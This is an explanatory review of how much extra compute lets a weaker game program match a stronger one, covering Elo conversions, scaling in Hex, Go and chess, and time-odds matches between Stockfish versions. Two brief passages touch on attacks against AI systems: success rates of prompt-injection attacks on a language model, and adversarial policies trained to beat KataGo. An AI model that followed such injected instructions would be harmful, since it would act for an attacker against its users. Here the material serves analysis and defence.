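# How much extra compute can offset a smarter opponent in adversarial settings

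## What is being compared and how it is measured

A player with a worse method than its opponent can try to make up the difference with more computing power. How well this works matters in practice wherever one party has to hold off another, such as in guarding a computer network against skilled intruders. Most of the measurements come from chess, Go and the connection game Hex, where the rules are fixed and researchers can repeat a contest thousands of times.

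Compute means the number of arithmetic operations a program uses, and the compute ratio is how many times more of it one side has than the other. Even a large ratio may not offset a smarter opponent. AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues matched it against a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which ran on 4 and won 100 games to 0. Twelve times the chips was not enough, but a score of 100–0 doesn't show how far short it fell.

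### How the programs choose a move

Both programs combine a neural network with a search. The network has two jobs. Its policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the right one, and its value output estimates who will win from a given position. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into its estimate for every move along the path. Then it starts again from the top. At each fork it picks the move with the highest value of

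Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far for that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has already tried it, N is how often the search has passed through the fork, and c is a constant. The second term favours likely moves that the search has neglected, and it shrinks as they get attention. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a simple case: the network likes a move that wins a pawn, the search finds a dangerous reply, and the remaining effort shifts to a safer alternative. Go programmers call each pass through the tree a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how hard such a program is thinking.

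The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays against itself and searches before every move. The searched moves are usually better than the network's first guesses, so training adjusts the network to predict those moves and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of self-play training.

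Compute is therefore used both in training, which produces the network before play, and in search, which happens at every move during play. Braun's chess program shows the effect of each. Its training took two and a half days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. It rates 1,658 on the scale described below when it plays the network's first choice without search, and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Training and search compute can partly replace each other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that in Hex on a 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less search for the same strength. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise.

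Most of these experiments don't count arithmetic operations directly, and the measures they use instead can mislead. Braun counts searches because seconds depend on the hardware and on what else the machine is running. But counts of positions are comparable only within one program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports tests in which AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, examined 80,000 chess positions a second. Its opponent Stockfish, then a champion engine with a handwritten evaluation, examined 70 million. That is almost 900 times as many, but it doesn't show that Stockfish had more compute, because AlphaZero ran a large neural network for each position.

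### Three ways to be smarter

A player's advantage can come from a better algorithm, a better-trained network, or specific knowledge of its opponent's weaknesses. Extra compute does not offset all three equally well.

A better algorithm gets more strength from the same compute, so a compute ratio is a natural measure of its advantage. The standard example is the Go program KataGo. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained it for about 1.4 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much. One of the improvements was to make the network predict who would own each point of the board at the end of the game. With only a win or a loss as feedback, the network needs many more games to learn which part of the board it misjudged.

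Two players can also use the same algorithm with different networks. Braun trained a small copy of the chess network, with 13.4 times fewer parameters, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches a move, the small network rates 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000, so it needs a hundred times as many searches to match it. The compute ratio is smaller, perhaps 7 or 8, because each search with the small network takes less compute. This figure is rough because Braun found that compute per search follows parameter count only loosely.

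Knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses is a different sort of advantage. Chess professionals study a particular rival's favourite openings, and a program can do something similar by training only to beat one opponent. The program is then called an adversary and its target the victim. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built adversaries that beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to human amateurs. They use the losses to amateurs as their test for an attack, and would have hesitated to call it one if the adversary had simply been a stronger Go player that took less compute to train. A single number for strength cannot represent such an adversary, because it is smarter than its victim in one narrow respect and far worse in general.

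### The Elo scale

The usual number for strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Glickman and Doan (2025) give this formula in *The US Chess Rating system*, the official specification for American tournaments. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Only differences count, so a rating of 3,000 on one list need not match 3,000 on another.

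The formula fits real games fairly well. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it against about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 engine games. The largest error came from ignoring the advantage of moving first, which is worth 35 to 39 Elo points. A smaller error grew with the rating gap, with the weaker player doing better than predicted among humans and worse among engines. Predictions for very unequal opponents may therefore be less reliable.

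Elo ratings also assume transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption completely. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations among Go programs and in human chess records. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when transitivity fails, a player's long-run rating depends on who plays whom.

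Even transitivity isn't enough, because rating gaps must also add up. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player examples where they don't. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player in the ordinary sense of being favored against everyone else. But if each pair plays once, B scores more points on average (1.40 against 1.10), so B gets the higher rating. Adding the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps implied by these win rates would predict that A beats C 96% of the time, but the true figure is 55%.

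### From a rating gap to a compute ratio

With ratings in hand, the basic conversion is short. Suppose a program gains d points each time its compute doubles. Multiplying its compute by r is the same as doubling it log₂(r) times, which adds d × log₂(r) points. To close a gap of G points the program needs G/d doublings, so

compute ratio for an even match = 2^(G/d)

A hypothetical program gains 100 points each time its compute doubles and faces an opponent 300 points stronger. It needs 3 doublings, or 8 times its original compute, to score evenly. If the compute is thinking time, this factor of 8 is the equivalent time odds.

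But an even match is a poor result for a defender. To score 99%, the program needs a lead of 798 points under the Elo formula. It must therefore gain 300 + 798 = 1,098 points, which takes about 11 doublings, or 2,000 times the compute. The table extends the example to other scores and to a program that gains only 50 points per doubling. Each ratio is the program's new compute divided by its compute when it was 300 points behind.

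| Target score | Rating lead needed | Compute ratio at 100 Elo per doubling | Compute ratio at 50 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8 | 64 |
| 90% | 382 | 113 | 12,700 |
| 99% | 798 | 2,000 | 4.1 million |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |

The estimate depends almost entirely on how much Elo each doubling of compute adds, because halving that gain squares the compute ratio needed to close a given gap. In a tournament held after AlphaGo Lee's defeat, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. At 100 points per doubling, AlphaGo Lee would have needed around 22,500 times more compute to match AlphaGo Zero, which is more than a million chips.

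That figure is extrapolated by assuming a constant gain per doubling of compute, so it is probably optimistic. Braun's chess program gained about 140 points per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches, but only about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000. If a program's rating levels off below its opponent's, no amount of extra compute will close the gap.

The compute ratio needed for an even match can also change with the amount of compute the stronger side has. Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. For example, if the stronger player starts 300 points ahead and gains 120 points per doubling of compute, while the weaker one gains 100, the weaker player at first needs 8 times as much compute as the stronger one to draw level. After both have doubled their compute ten times, the gap is 500 points and the ratio is 32.

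### Scoring well and holding out

A defender often has to survive every attempt, so a score of 99%, which is an average over games, can still be unsafe. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A defender that fails in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. To have a 99% chance of surviving all 100, its failure rate must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. In a game without draws, the invented program above would need 19 doublings to reach that rate, or roughly half a million times its original compute, compared with 8 times for an even match.

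Average success and repeated success can rank systems differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats them as separate quantities, capability and reliability. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI models 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. An attacker who needs only one success would prefer the Gemini model, while a defender who must succeed every time would prefer the Opus model.

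Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an earlier Anthropic language model against instructions hidden in the text it reads. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Presumably some test cases were much harder to break than others, so repeated attempts on them kept failing. Dependence can also help the attacker. If an opponent never changes and always answers the same moves in the same way, an attacker who has found one winning line can play it again.

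In some contests the defender has an easier task, because a draw is enough. In its 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. If Stockfish had needed only to avoid defeat, it would have succeeded in 72 games against a plainly better player. Berg found that equally rated engines draw between 46% and 84% of their games, and that stronger engines draw more often. Chess players have long believed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, a defender with enough compute to play perfectly could not lose to anyone. Go usually has no draws, because the second player typically receives 7.5 points in compensation and the half point rules out a tie.

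## Rating gained per doubling when the program stays the same

Researchers measure how much a program gains from doubled compute by keeping its method fixed and changing only how long it trains or how far it searches. The measured gains range from 14 to more than 300 Elo points per doubling. They are usually largest when the program has little compute, and in chess they shrink sharply as compute grows.

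### Training compute in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones chose Hex because changing the board size makes the game harder or easier without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Including copies saved during training, there were 2,800 players, which played about 700 million games against each other. All of them used the same amount of search, so only training compute varied. Jones set the top of the rating scale by assigning zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

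A single network starts out playing at random, improves for a while and then levels off. Jones therefore looked at the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. As compute increases, this rating barely changes at first. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo per tenfold increase, or 150 per doubling, until play is perfect.

Each step up in Hex board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so a 9×9 board needed about 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Yet a single slope fitted all seven board sizes, and the curves from small boards predicted those from larger ones. On a larger board, rating starts to rise only at a higher level of compute, but each doubling then adds as much rating as it does on a smaller board.

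### Two wins in three

Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. This is slightly low for a slope of 150 points per doubling, which gives 70% by the Elo formula. A two-thirds win rate corresponds to a lead of 120 points.

Two thirds is also the answer in a much simpler game, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out to Jones. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. Suppose A draws n numbers and B draws m. All n + m numbers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. Since n of them belong to A,

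probability that A wins = n / (n + m)

If A has twice as much compute, n = 2m and A wins with probability 2m/3m, or 2/3. The odds are always n to m, so A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points. Each doubling of A's compute adds about 120 points, and each tenfold increase adds 400, however much compute the players already have.

Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each player having a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute, but says the match may be a coincidence. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result as a baseline for AI agents built on language models. Four such agents worked on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a piece of code, and the paper compares the best solutions found after different amounts of work. Early on, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in work. By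 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), all four had fallen below that rate in the pooled results. At that stage, starting afresh would have been a better use of tokens than continuing. On one packing problem, three separate sessions beat a single long one by 264 points with the same total number of tokens.

Making fresh attempts yields 120 points per doubling only if something can recognise the best attempt and attempts never tie. Both conditions hold for a problem with a fine-grained automatic score. Chess meets neither, because a program can't be sure which of several candidate moves is best, and many games end in draws.

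### The same method in other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment on Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five stones and rotate a quarter of the board on every turn. The ratings of about 2,000 AlphaZero players again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute, right up to perfect play. But the slope was less than half as steep as in Hex. Neumann and Gros describe it with an exponent α:

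expected score = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

Here C₁ is the player's training compute and C₂ is its opponent's. In the random-number game, α = 1, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three, but α varies between games. Jones's Hex results give about 1.3, while Connect Four and Pentago both give 0.55. At 0.55, a tenfold increase in compute adds 220 rating points and a doubling adds 66, so a player with twice the compute scores only 59%.

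Neumann and Gros could not say why the slopes differ. Jones made the networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider, so the networks, rather than the games, may explain the difference. The slope also holds only if the player uses its compute well. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the best network size grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in compute. If a player kept training the same small network, its rating would level off.

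Extra compute can make a player worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and the seed-sowing game Oware, larger networks were stronger up to a point, after which ratings fell. Oware players with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play does not explain the decline. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, which makes endgame positions unusually common in the training data. The largest networks got better at these positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more.

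The straight-line pattern extends beyond board games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits the same kind of line to programs that learn single-player tasks, comparing their results as if the programs had played each other.

### Trading training for search

Jones also varied the search, from 1 to 512 positions per move, and found that ten times more training replaces fifteen times more search. Ten times more training adds about 500 points, so fifteen times more search does too. Each doubling of search therefore adds roughly 130 points, a little less than a doubling of training.

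The best split of compute between training and search depends on how much the program will play. If Jones's exchange rate held everywhere, a program would reach a given rating with the least total compute when its training used about 1.2 times as much as all the searches it will ever run. A program that will play a million games should then train much longer, and search much less per move, than one that will play ten. The exchange is limited, though, because the rating of each of Jones's networks levelled off as its search grew, and no program can search less than one position.

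In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace search in chess with a neural network. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate 15 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 24 years on one machine, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. Without search, this network rated 2,299 in their tournament. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, rated 2,292 when it played its network's first choice. With a modest 400 searches per move, Leela reached 2,858, well above the searchless network. Doubling the searchless network from 136 million to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points.

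### Search compute in Go

The paper on training adversaries against KataGo also compares the ratings of several KataGo networks at different numbers of visits, to gauge the victim's strength. Ratings rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of visits, and the lines for weak and strong networks have about the same shape. Extending the line for an older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, a 50-fold increase, gives a gain of 834 points. That is 148 points for each of the 5.6 doublings, almost exactly Jones's slope for training in Hex.

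But the 834 points are an extrapolation, and the line is not perfectly straight. A newer KataGo network gained about 1,440 points between 8 and 512 visits, or 240 per doubling. The gain per doubling therefore probably shrinks in Go too, but it starts high and remains large even when the program already searches enough to be superhuman.

### Search compute in chess

Chess programs reach diminishing returns much sooner. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the thinking time, then played that copy against one with half its time, and so on for twelve steps.

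| Positions searched per move, before and after halving | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million → 8.7 million | 14 |
| 8.7 million → 4.4 million | 20 |
| 4.4 million → 2.2 million | 28 |
| 2.2 million → 1.1 million | 35 |
| 1.1 million → 546,000 | 108 |
| 546,000 → 273,000 | 67 |
| 273,000 → 137,000 | 53 |
| 137,000 → 68,000 | 175 |
| 68,000 → 34,000 | 86 |
| 34,000 → 17,000 | 277 |
| 17,000 → 8,500 | 201 |
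| 8,500 → 4,300 | 335 |

The numbers are noisy because Hippke played only 100 games for the early steps and 1,000 for the later ones. If 80% of the games were draws, a 100-game match would have a standard error of about 16 points. The true loss at the top could then be anything from almost zero to about 45 points.

Larger tests show the same trend with less noise. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a tester doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo 9.3 eight times and played 3,000 games for each doubling. The successive gains were 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni ran Stockfish 13 with up to 256 million positions per move, and its rating curve was almost flat at the highest counts. Leela Chess Zero gained about 800 points between 1 and 100 positions per move,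 or about 120 per doubling, but its curve also flattened beyond 10,000 positions.

Weaker engines gain more rating from a doubling of thinking time. *Time odds matches* (Schröder, 2021) tested eleven engines at 1 to 16 seconds per move. Stockfish 14, the strongest, gained 38 points from the first doubling and 24 from the last. Fruit 2.1, which is about 1,000 points weaker, gained 121 and 112 from the same doublings.

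### Why the gains in chess shrink

Draws explain much of this. When most games are drawn, even a clearly stronger player scores close to 50%, which the Elo formula converts into a small rating lead. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% gives it a lead of only 60 points. Without the draws, its lead would be about 390 points.

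In Schröder's test, which matched a copy of each engine given one second against a copy given two, Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games and Fruit drew 39%. Among the decisive games, the Stockfish copy with more time won about five for every one it lost, while the Fruit copy with more time won fewer than four. By that measure, the extra second helped Stockfish at least as much as it helped Fruit, although Stockfish's Elo gain was less than a third of Fruit's.

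In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Hair measured how many rating points the engine Gaviota gained per doubling at budgets from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move. The gain fell from 194 points to 124 over that range, but only from 265 to 245 when Hair left out the draws.

The results are similar for stronger engines. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, lists matches in which Stockfish 14 has varying amounts of time against a newer version whose time stays fixed. The testers used an ordinary set of opening positions and another set that gives one side a clear advantage, so that fewer games end in draws. They played each opening twice, with colours reversed, and also calculated a rating that counts only the pairs of games that one engine won. The table gives Stockfish 14's gain from two doublings of its time. The two rating scales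 have different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Time for the game | Openings | Elo gained | Gain when drawn pairs don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 seconds | Ordinary | 26 | 61 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | Unbalanced | 59 | 57 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | Ordinary | 12 | 53 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | Unbalanced | 42 | 48 |

With ordinary openings, the Elo gain at the longer time is less than half the gain at the shorter one. When drawn pairs are excluded, the gain is only about 13% smaller at the longer time. Draws therefore account for most, but not all, of the flattening on the ordinary Elo scale.

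Draws limit what extra compute can achieve for a player that has to win, but the Elo gain greatly understates the benefit to a defender that needs only a draw. In one match from the Stockfish wiki, a copy with eight times as much thinking time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. Its lead was 218 Elo points, which in a game without draws would mean losing 22% of the time, compared with the 0.5% it lost in this match.

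The obvious explanation for the flattening in small games is that the players are close to perfect play. When Neumann and Gros enlarged their Connect Four networks, the trend broke only once the players were within about 10 points of a program that had solved the game. No such program exists for chess, so nobody can measure the remaining distance directly. Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that today's best engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed, but tests on the Stockfish wiki suggest otherwise. In those tests, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 28 to 39 points for every version from Stockfish 5 to 17.1, or around 100 points per doubling. In a separate set of very fast games, however, the advantage fell from 38 points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15.

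Even a perfect player would not have one fixed rating. Kai Laskos, a regular contributor to TalkChess, once estimated that Komodo would stop gaining at around 3,700 to 3,800 points, but withdrew such general estimates in a later post in *Doubling of time control* because the ceiling depends on the openings and the opponents. An engine that sets traps can keep beating imperfect opponents, while one that picks any move that preserves the draw may score worse against them, even though it never makes a mistake.

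Developers also tune engines for particular speeds. Hippke explains that they need thousands of games to test each change, so they mostly use very fast games, and nobody optimises for the tiny searches at the bottom of the table. Stockfish 8's enormous losses there may be partly due to poor tuning for slow hardware. Meloni's results support this because Stockfish's older handwritten evaluation did at least as well as its neural network below about 800 positions per move. At the other end, Houdini 3's gain dropped below 70 points per doubling only above 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's did so at around 1 million. The point at which returns diminish therefore depends partly on the engine, and developers with a great deal of compute could redesign theirs to use it better.

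A smaller part of the flattening comes from how programs use their hardware. Engines store positions they have already examined, and a long search can fill that memory. For Stockfish 15.1 in games of about four minutes, cutting the memory from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 95 points. The Komodo test used the same 128 megabytes throughout, which may have limited the longest searches. Extra processors also help less than extra time. In the Stockfish wiki's tests, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, while eight processors added 179. At the largest budget, Braun ran up to 16 searches at once, so each started without the others' results, which probably accounts for some of the flattening in Braun's curve.

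### Games against a copy of itself

Most of these slopes come from games between versions of one program. Such games tend to exaggerate differences in strength, and Schröder calls ratings computed from them "imaginary". Both versions evaluate positions the same way, so the one with more time searches the same lines a little deeper. A different program makes different mistakes, and searching deeper with the same evaluation doesn't always expose them.

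The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, which included several versions of the same programs, Leela gained 566 points when it ran 400 searches per move instead of playing its first choice. Against other chess programs on the website Lichess, the same change added 396 points. The two groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only a rough indication. Jones's Hex slope and the KataGo curve both come from games among closely related players, so a program facing an unrelated opponent would probably need more compute than they imply. Braun avoided the problem by measuring every search budget against Stockfish.

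### Closing a 400-point gap

Suppose a program is rated 400 points below its opponent, so its expected score is 9%. The table shows how much more compute it would need for an even match if its gain per doubling stayed constant.

| Source of the slope | Elo per doubling | Doublings needed | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | 150 | 2.7 | 6 |
| KataGo, search | 148 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Random-number game | 120 | 3.3 | 10 |
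| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 66 | 6.0 | 66 |
| Komodo 9.3, longest search | 51 | 7.8 | 230 |
| Stockfish 14, 8 to 16 seconds | 24 | 16.7 | 100,000 |
| Stockfish 8, longest search | 14 | 28.6 | 400 million |

The chess figures are too low because they were calculated as if the gain stops shrinking. Stockfish 8's last three doublings added 28, 20 and 14 points, each about 70% of the one before. If that pattern continued, all further doublings together would add only about 33 points, and the program would never close the gap. A contributor to the Komodo thread fitted a curve that levels off less than 100 points above the highest rating tested. That type of curve always has a ceiling, so the fit doesn't prove that one exists, but it matches the measured ratings to within about 20 points.

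The rating gained per doubling depends as much on how much compute a program already uses as on which program it is. Stockfish 8 could gain 400 rating points from about two and a half times as much compute if it started at 4,300 positions per move, but if it started at 17.5 million, it might not gain them from any amount. A side that already has far more compute than its opponent is likely to be in the range where adding more helps least.

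## Matches in which the weaker program gets more time

A match can measure the compute ratio directly, whereas rating curves give it only indirectly. The weaker program gets more and more thinking time until it scores evenly against the stronger one. The ratio of their thinking times is then the equivalent time odds, which is also a compute ratio if both programs run on the same machine.

### Time odds and Elo

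The best data come from the matches in *Useful data* between Stockfish 14, from 2021, and Stockfish 17, from 2024. Version 17 had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move in the fast games, and six times as much in the slow games. Every match consisted of 35,840 pairs of games, from either ordinary or unbalanced openings.

The table gives version 17's lead over version 14 with equal time, and the factor by which version 14's time had to increase for an even score.

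| Games | Openings | Elo lead of version 17 | Equivalent time odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Ordinary | 108 | about 5 |
| Fast | Unbalanced | 165 | about 6.5 |
| Slow | Ordinary | 72 | more than 8 |
| Slow | Unbalanced | 164 | more than 8 |

In slower games, the stronger program's Elo lead shrinks by a third with ordinary openings but stays the same with unbalanced ones. The time odds needed for an even score rise in both cases. Time odds are the steadier measure because extra draws shrink an Elo lead but don't change an even score. They also don't depend on the rating formula, since an even score means a lead of zero under any formula.

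Time odds have limits too. They apply to one length of game, and they describe only an even match.

### Six times in fast games, perhaps sixteen in slow ones

In the fast games with unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 was still 7 Elo points ahead when version 14 had six times as much time, but 18 points behind when version 14 had eight times as much. With ordinary openings, version 14 took the lead somewhere between four and six times as much time. The wiki rounds the ratio at which the two versions are equal to 6. Stockfish's developers told users when they released version 17 that it could analyse games at least 6 times faster than version 14, at roughly the same quality.

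For the slow games the wiki gives 16, but the longest odds tested there were 8, and version 17 was still ahead. The 16 is therefore an extrapolation. It rests on the rating that leaves out evenly split pairs:

pair rating = 100 × log₁₀(W / L)

W is the number of pairs that version 17 won, counting each 2–0 win twice, and L is the same count for version 14. When version 14's time rose from four to eight times version 17's, version 17's lead on this scale fell from 98 to 50 with unbalanced openings and from 100 to 48 with ordinary ones. If another doubling, to 16 times, reduced the lead by the same amount, it would be close to zero.

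That last step is uncertain in both directions. Version 14 would need more than 16 times as much time if it gained less from each further doubling. This is quite possible, because with unbalanced openings it gained 61 points from each of its first two doublings and only 48 from the third. With ordinary openings, however, a straight line through the ordinary Elo leads reaches zero at around 12 times. The matches themselves establish that the factor is above 8 in slow games and between 5 and 7 in fast ones.

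### Avoiding defeat takes less time than winning

The last match in the slow series, which used ordinary openings and gave version 14 eight times as much time, shows that an even score is a poor indicator of safety. Of the 35,840 pairs, 32,949 were split evenly. Version 17 won 2,169 of the rest and version 14 won 722, a ratio of three to one. Version 17's lead is a clear 48 points by the pair rating but only 7 by Elo.

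With eight times as much time as its opponent, version 14 lost 6% of the pairs, down from 38% when the times were equal. But the share it won rose only from 0.4% to 2%, so the extra time was almost no help for a player that has to win. The next table gives the results for all the matches with ordinary openings.

| Time for version 14 | Fast: won by 17 | Fast: won by 14 | Slow: won by 17 | Slow: won by 14 |
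|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as version 17 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 37.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 times | 14.7% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| 6 times | 9.2% | 11.8% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 8 times | 6.2% | 14.3% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

With eight times as much time as version 17, version 14 lost about 6% of pairs in both fast and slow games. It still needed a considerably larger time advantage for an even score in the slow games, because there it lost the ability to beat version 17.

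How much extra time helps the weaker engine depends on the starting position. With unbalanced openings and eight times as much time as its opponent, version 14 lost 21% of the fast game pairs and 39% of the slow ones. An engine can use extra time to hold a draw from a level position, but it does much worse when it must regularly defend a bad one, and worse still when the stronger side also has longer to think.

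In the slow games with ordinary openings, raising version 14's time from four to eight times version 17's halved the share of pairs it lost, to 6%. If every further doubling halved that share again, version 14 would need about 50 times version 17's time to lose only 1% of pairs, and nearly 500 times to lose 0.1%. These figures slightly understate the time needed by a defender that has to survive every game, because a pair in which each engine wins one game counts as even rather than lost.

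### Old engines on new hardware

In 2021, Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment to settle how software and hardware compare in chess. He wanted to know how easily researchers can improve algorithms, as a guide to how fast AI might advance once AI systems do much of the research. Chess is not very similar to that problem, but it has a long history and a consistent measure of success.

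In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, Christiano points out that the value of better software depends on the level of play. Programmers write engines for the computers of their day, so a new engine may be better partly because it suits faster machines. To separate this from improvement at any speed, Christiano proposed two matches between the same pair of engines:

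- The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time, and the new engine gets less and less compute until it can only just beat the old one.
- The new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets more and more compute until it can compete.

Christiano supposes that the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware in one match, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the other. Better software would then be worth a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. The difference would be due to adaptation to bigger computers.

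After measuring how Stockfish 8 weakens on slower hardware, Hippke tested how much extra compute an older engine needs to match a newer one in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). In the first attempt, Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a 1990s engine running on a modern computer, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

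Hippke also estimated how much of this gap ordinary hardware progress would have closed. A good desktop processor ran Stockfish about 8 times faster in 2021 than in 2013, and 8 times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on CCRL, a rating list covering many engines, and 631 in Stockfish's tests against its own earlier versions. Hippke divided 189 by each gap and concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the rating progress.

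This estimate is probably too high. If the testers ran both versions on equal hardware, as is usual, the two rating gaps measure only the software gain, and the hardware gain must be added to them. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points (33%) or 189 of 820 (23%). The compute ratios give a similar share without using ratings. Software was worth a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or about 38%.

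Other methods attribute more of the improvement to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) credits computing power with between 49% and 94% of the improvement in several fields, including chess, Go and weather prediction. The share depends on the period and the level of performance at which it is measured, as Christiano pointed out. The factor of 32 is easier to interpret because it comes from one specific comparison between two named programs.

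Hippke's result comes from fast chess, with games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke considered about 100 games enough for a useful estimate, whereas Stockfish's developers recommend tens of thousands for measuring small differences between top engines. It is doubtful that the result holds in longer games, although Hippke expected it to. In later matches between versions 14 and 17, the factor more than doubled, by the wiki's estimate, when the games became six times longer.

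### AlphaZero with a fraction of the time

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 over 1,000 games, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. When they cut AlphaZero's time to a tenth and left Stockfish with the full three hours, AlphaZero still won the match. According to Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

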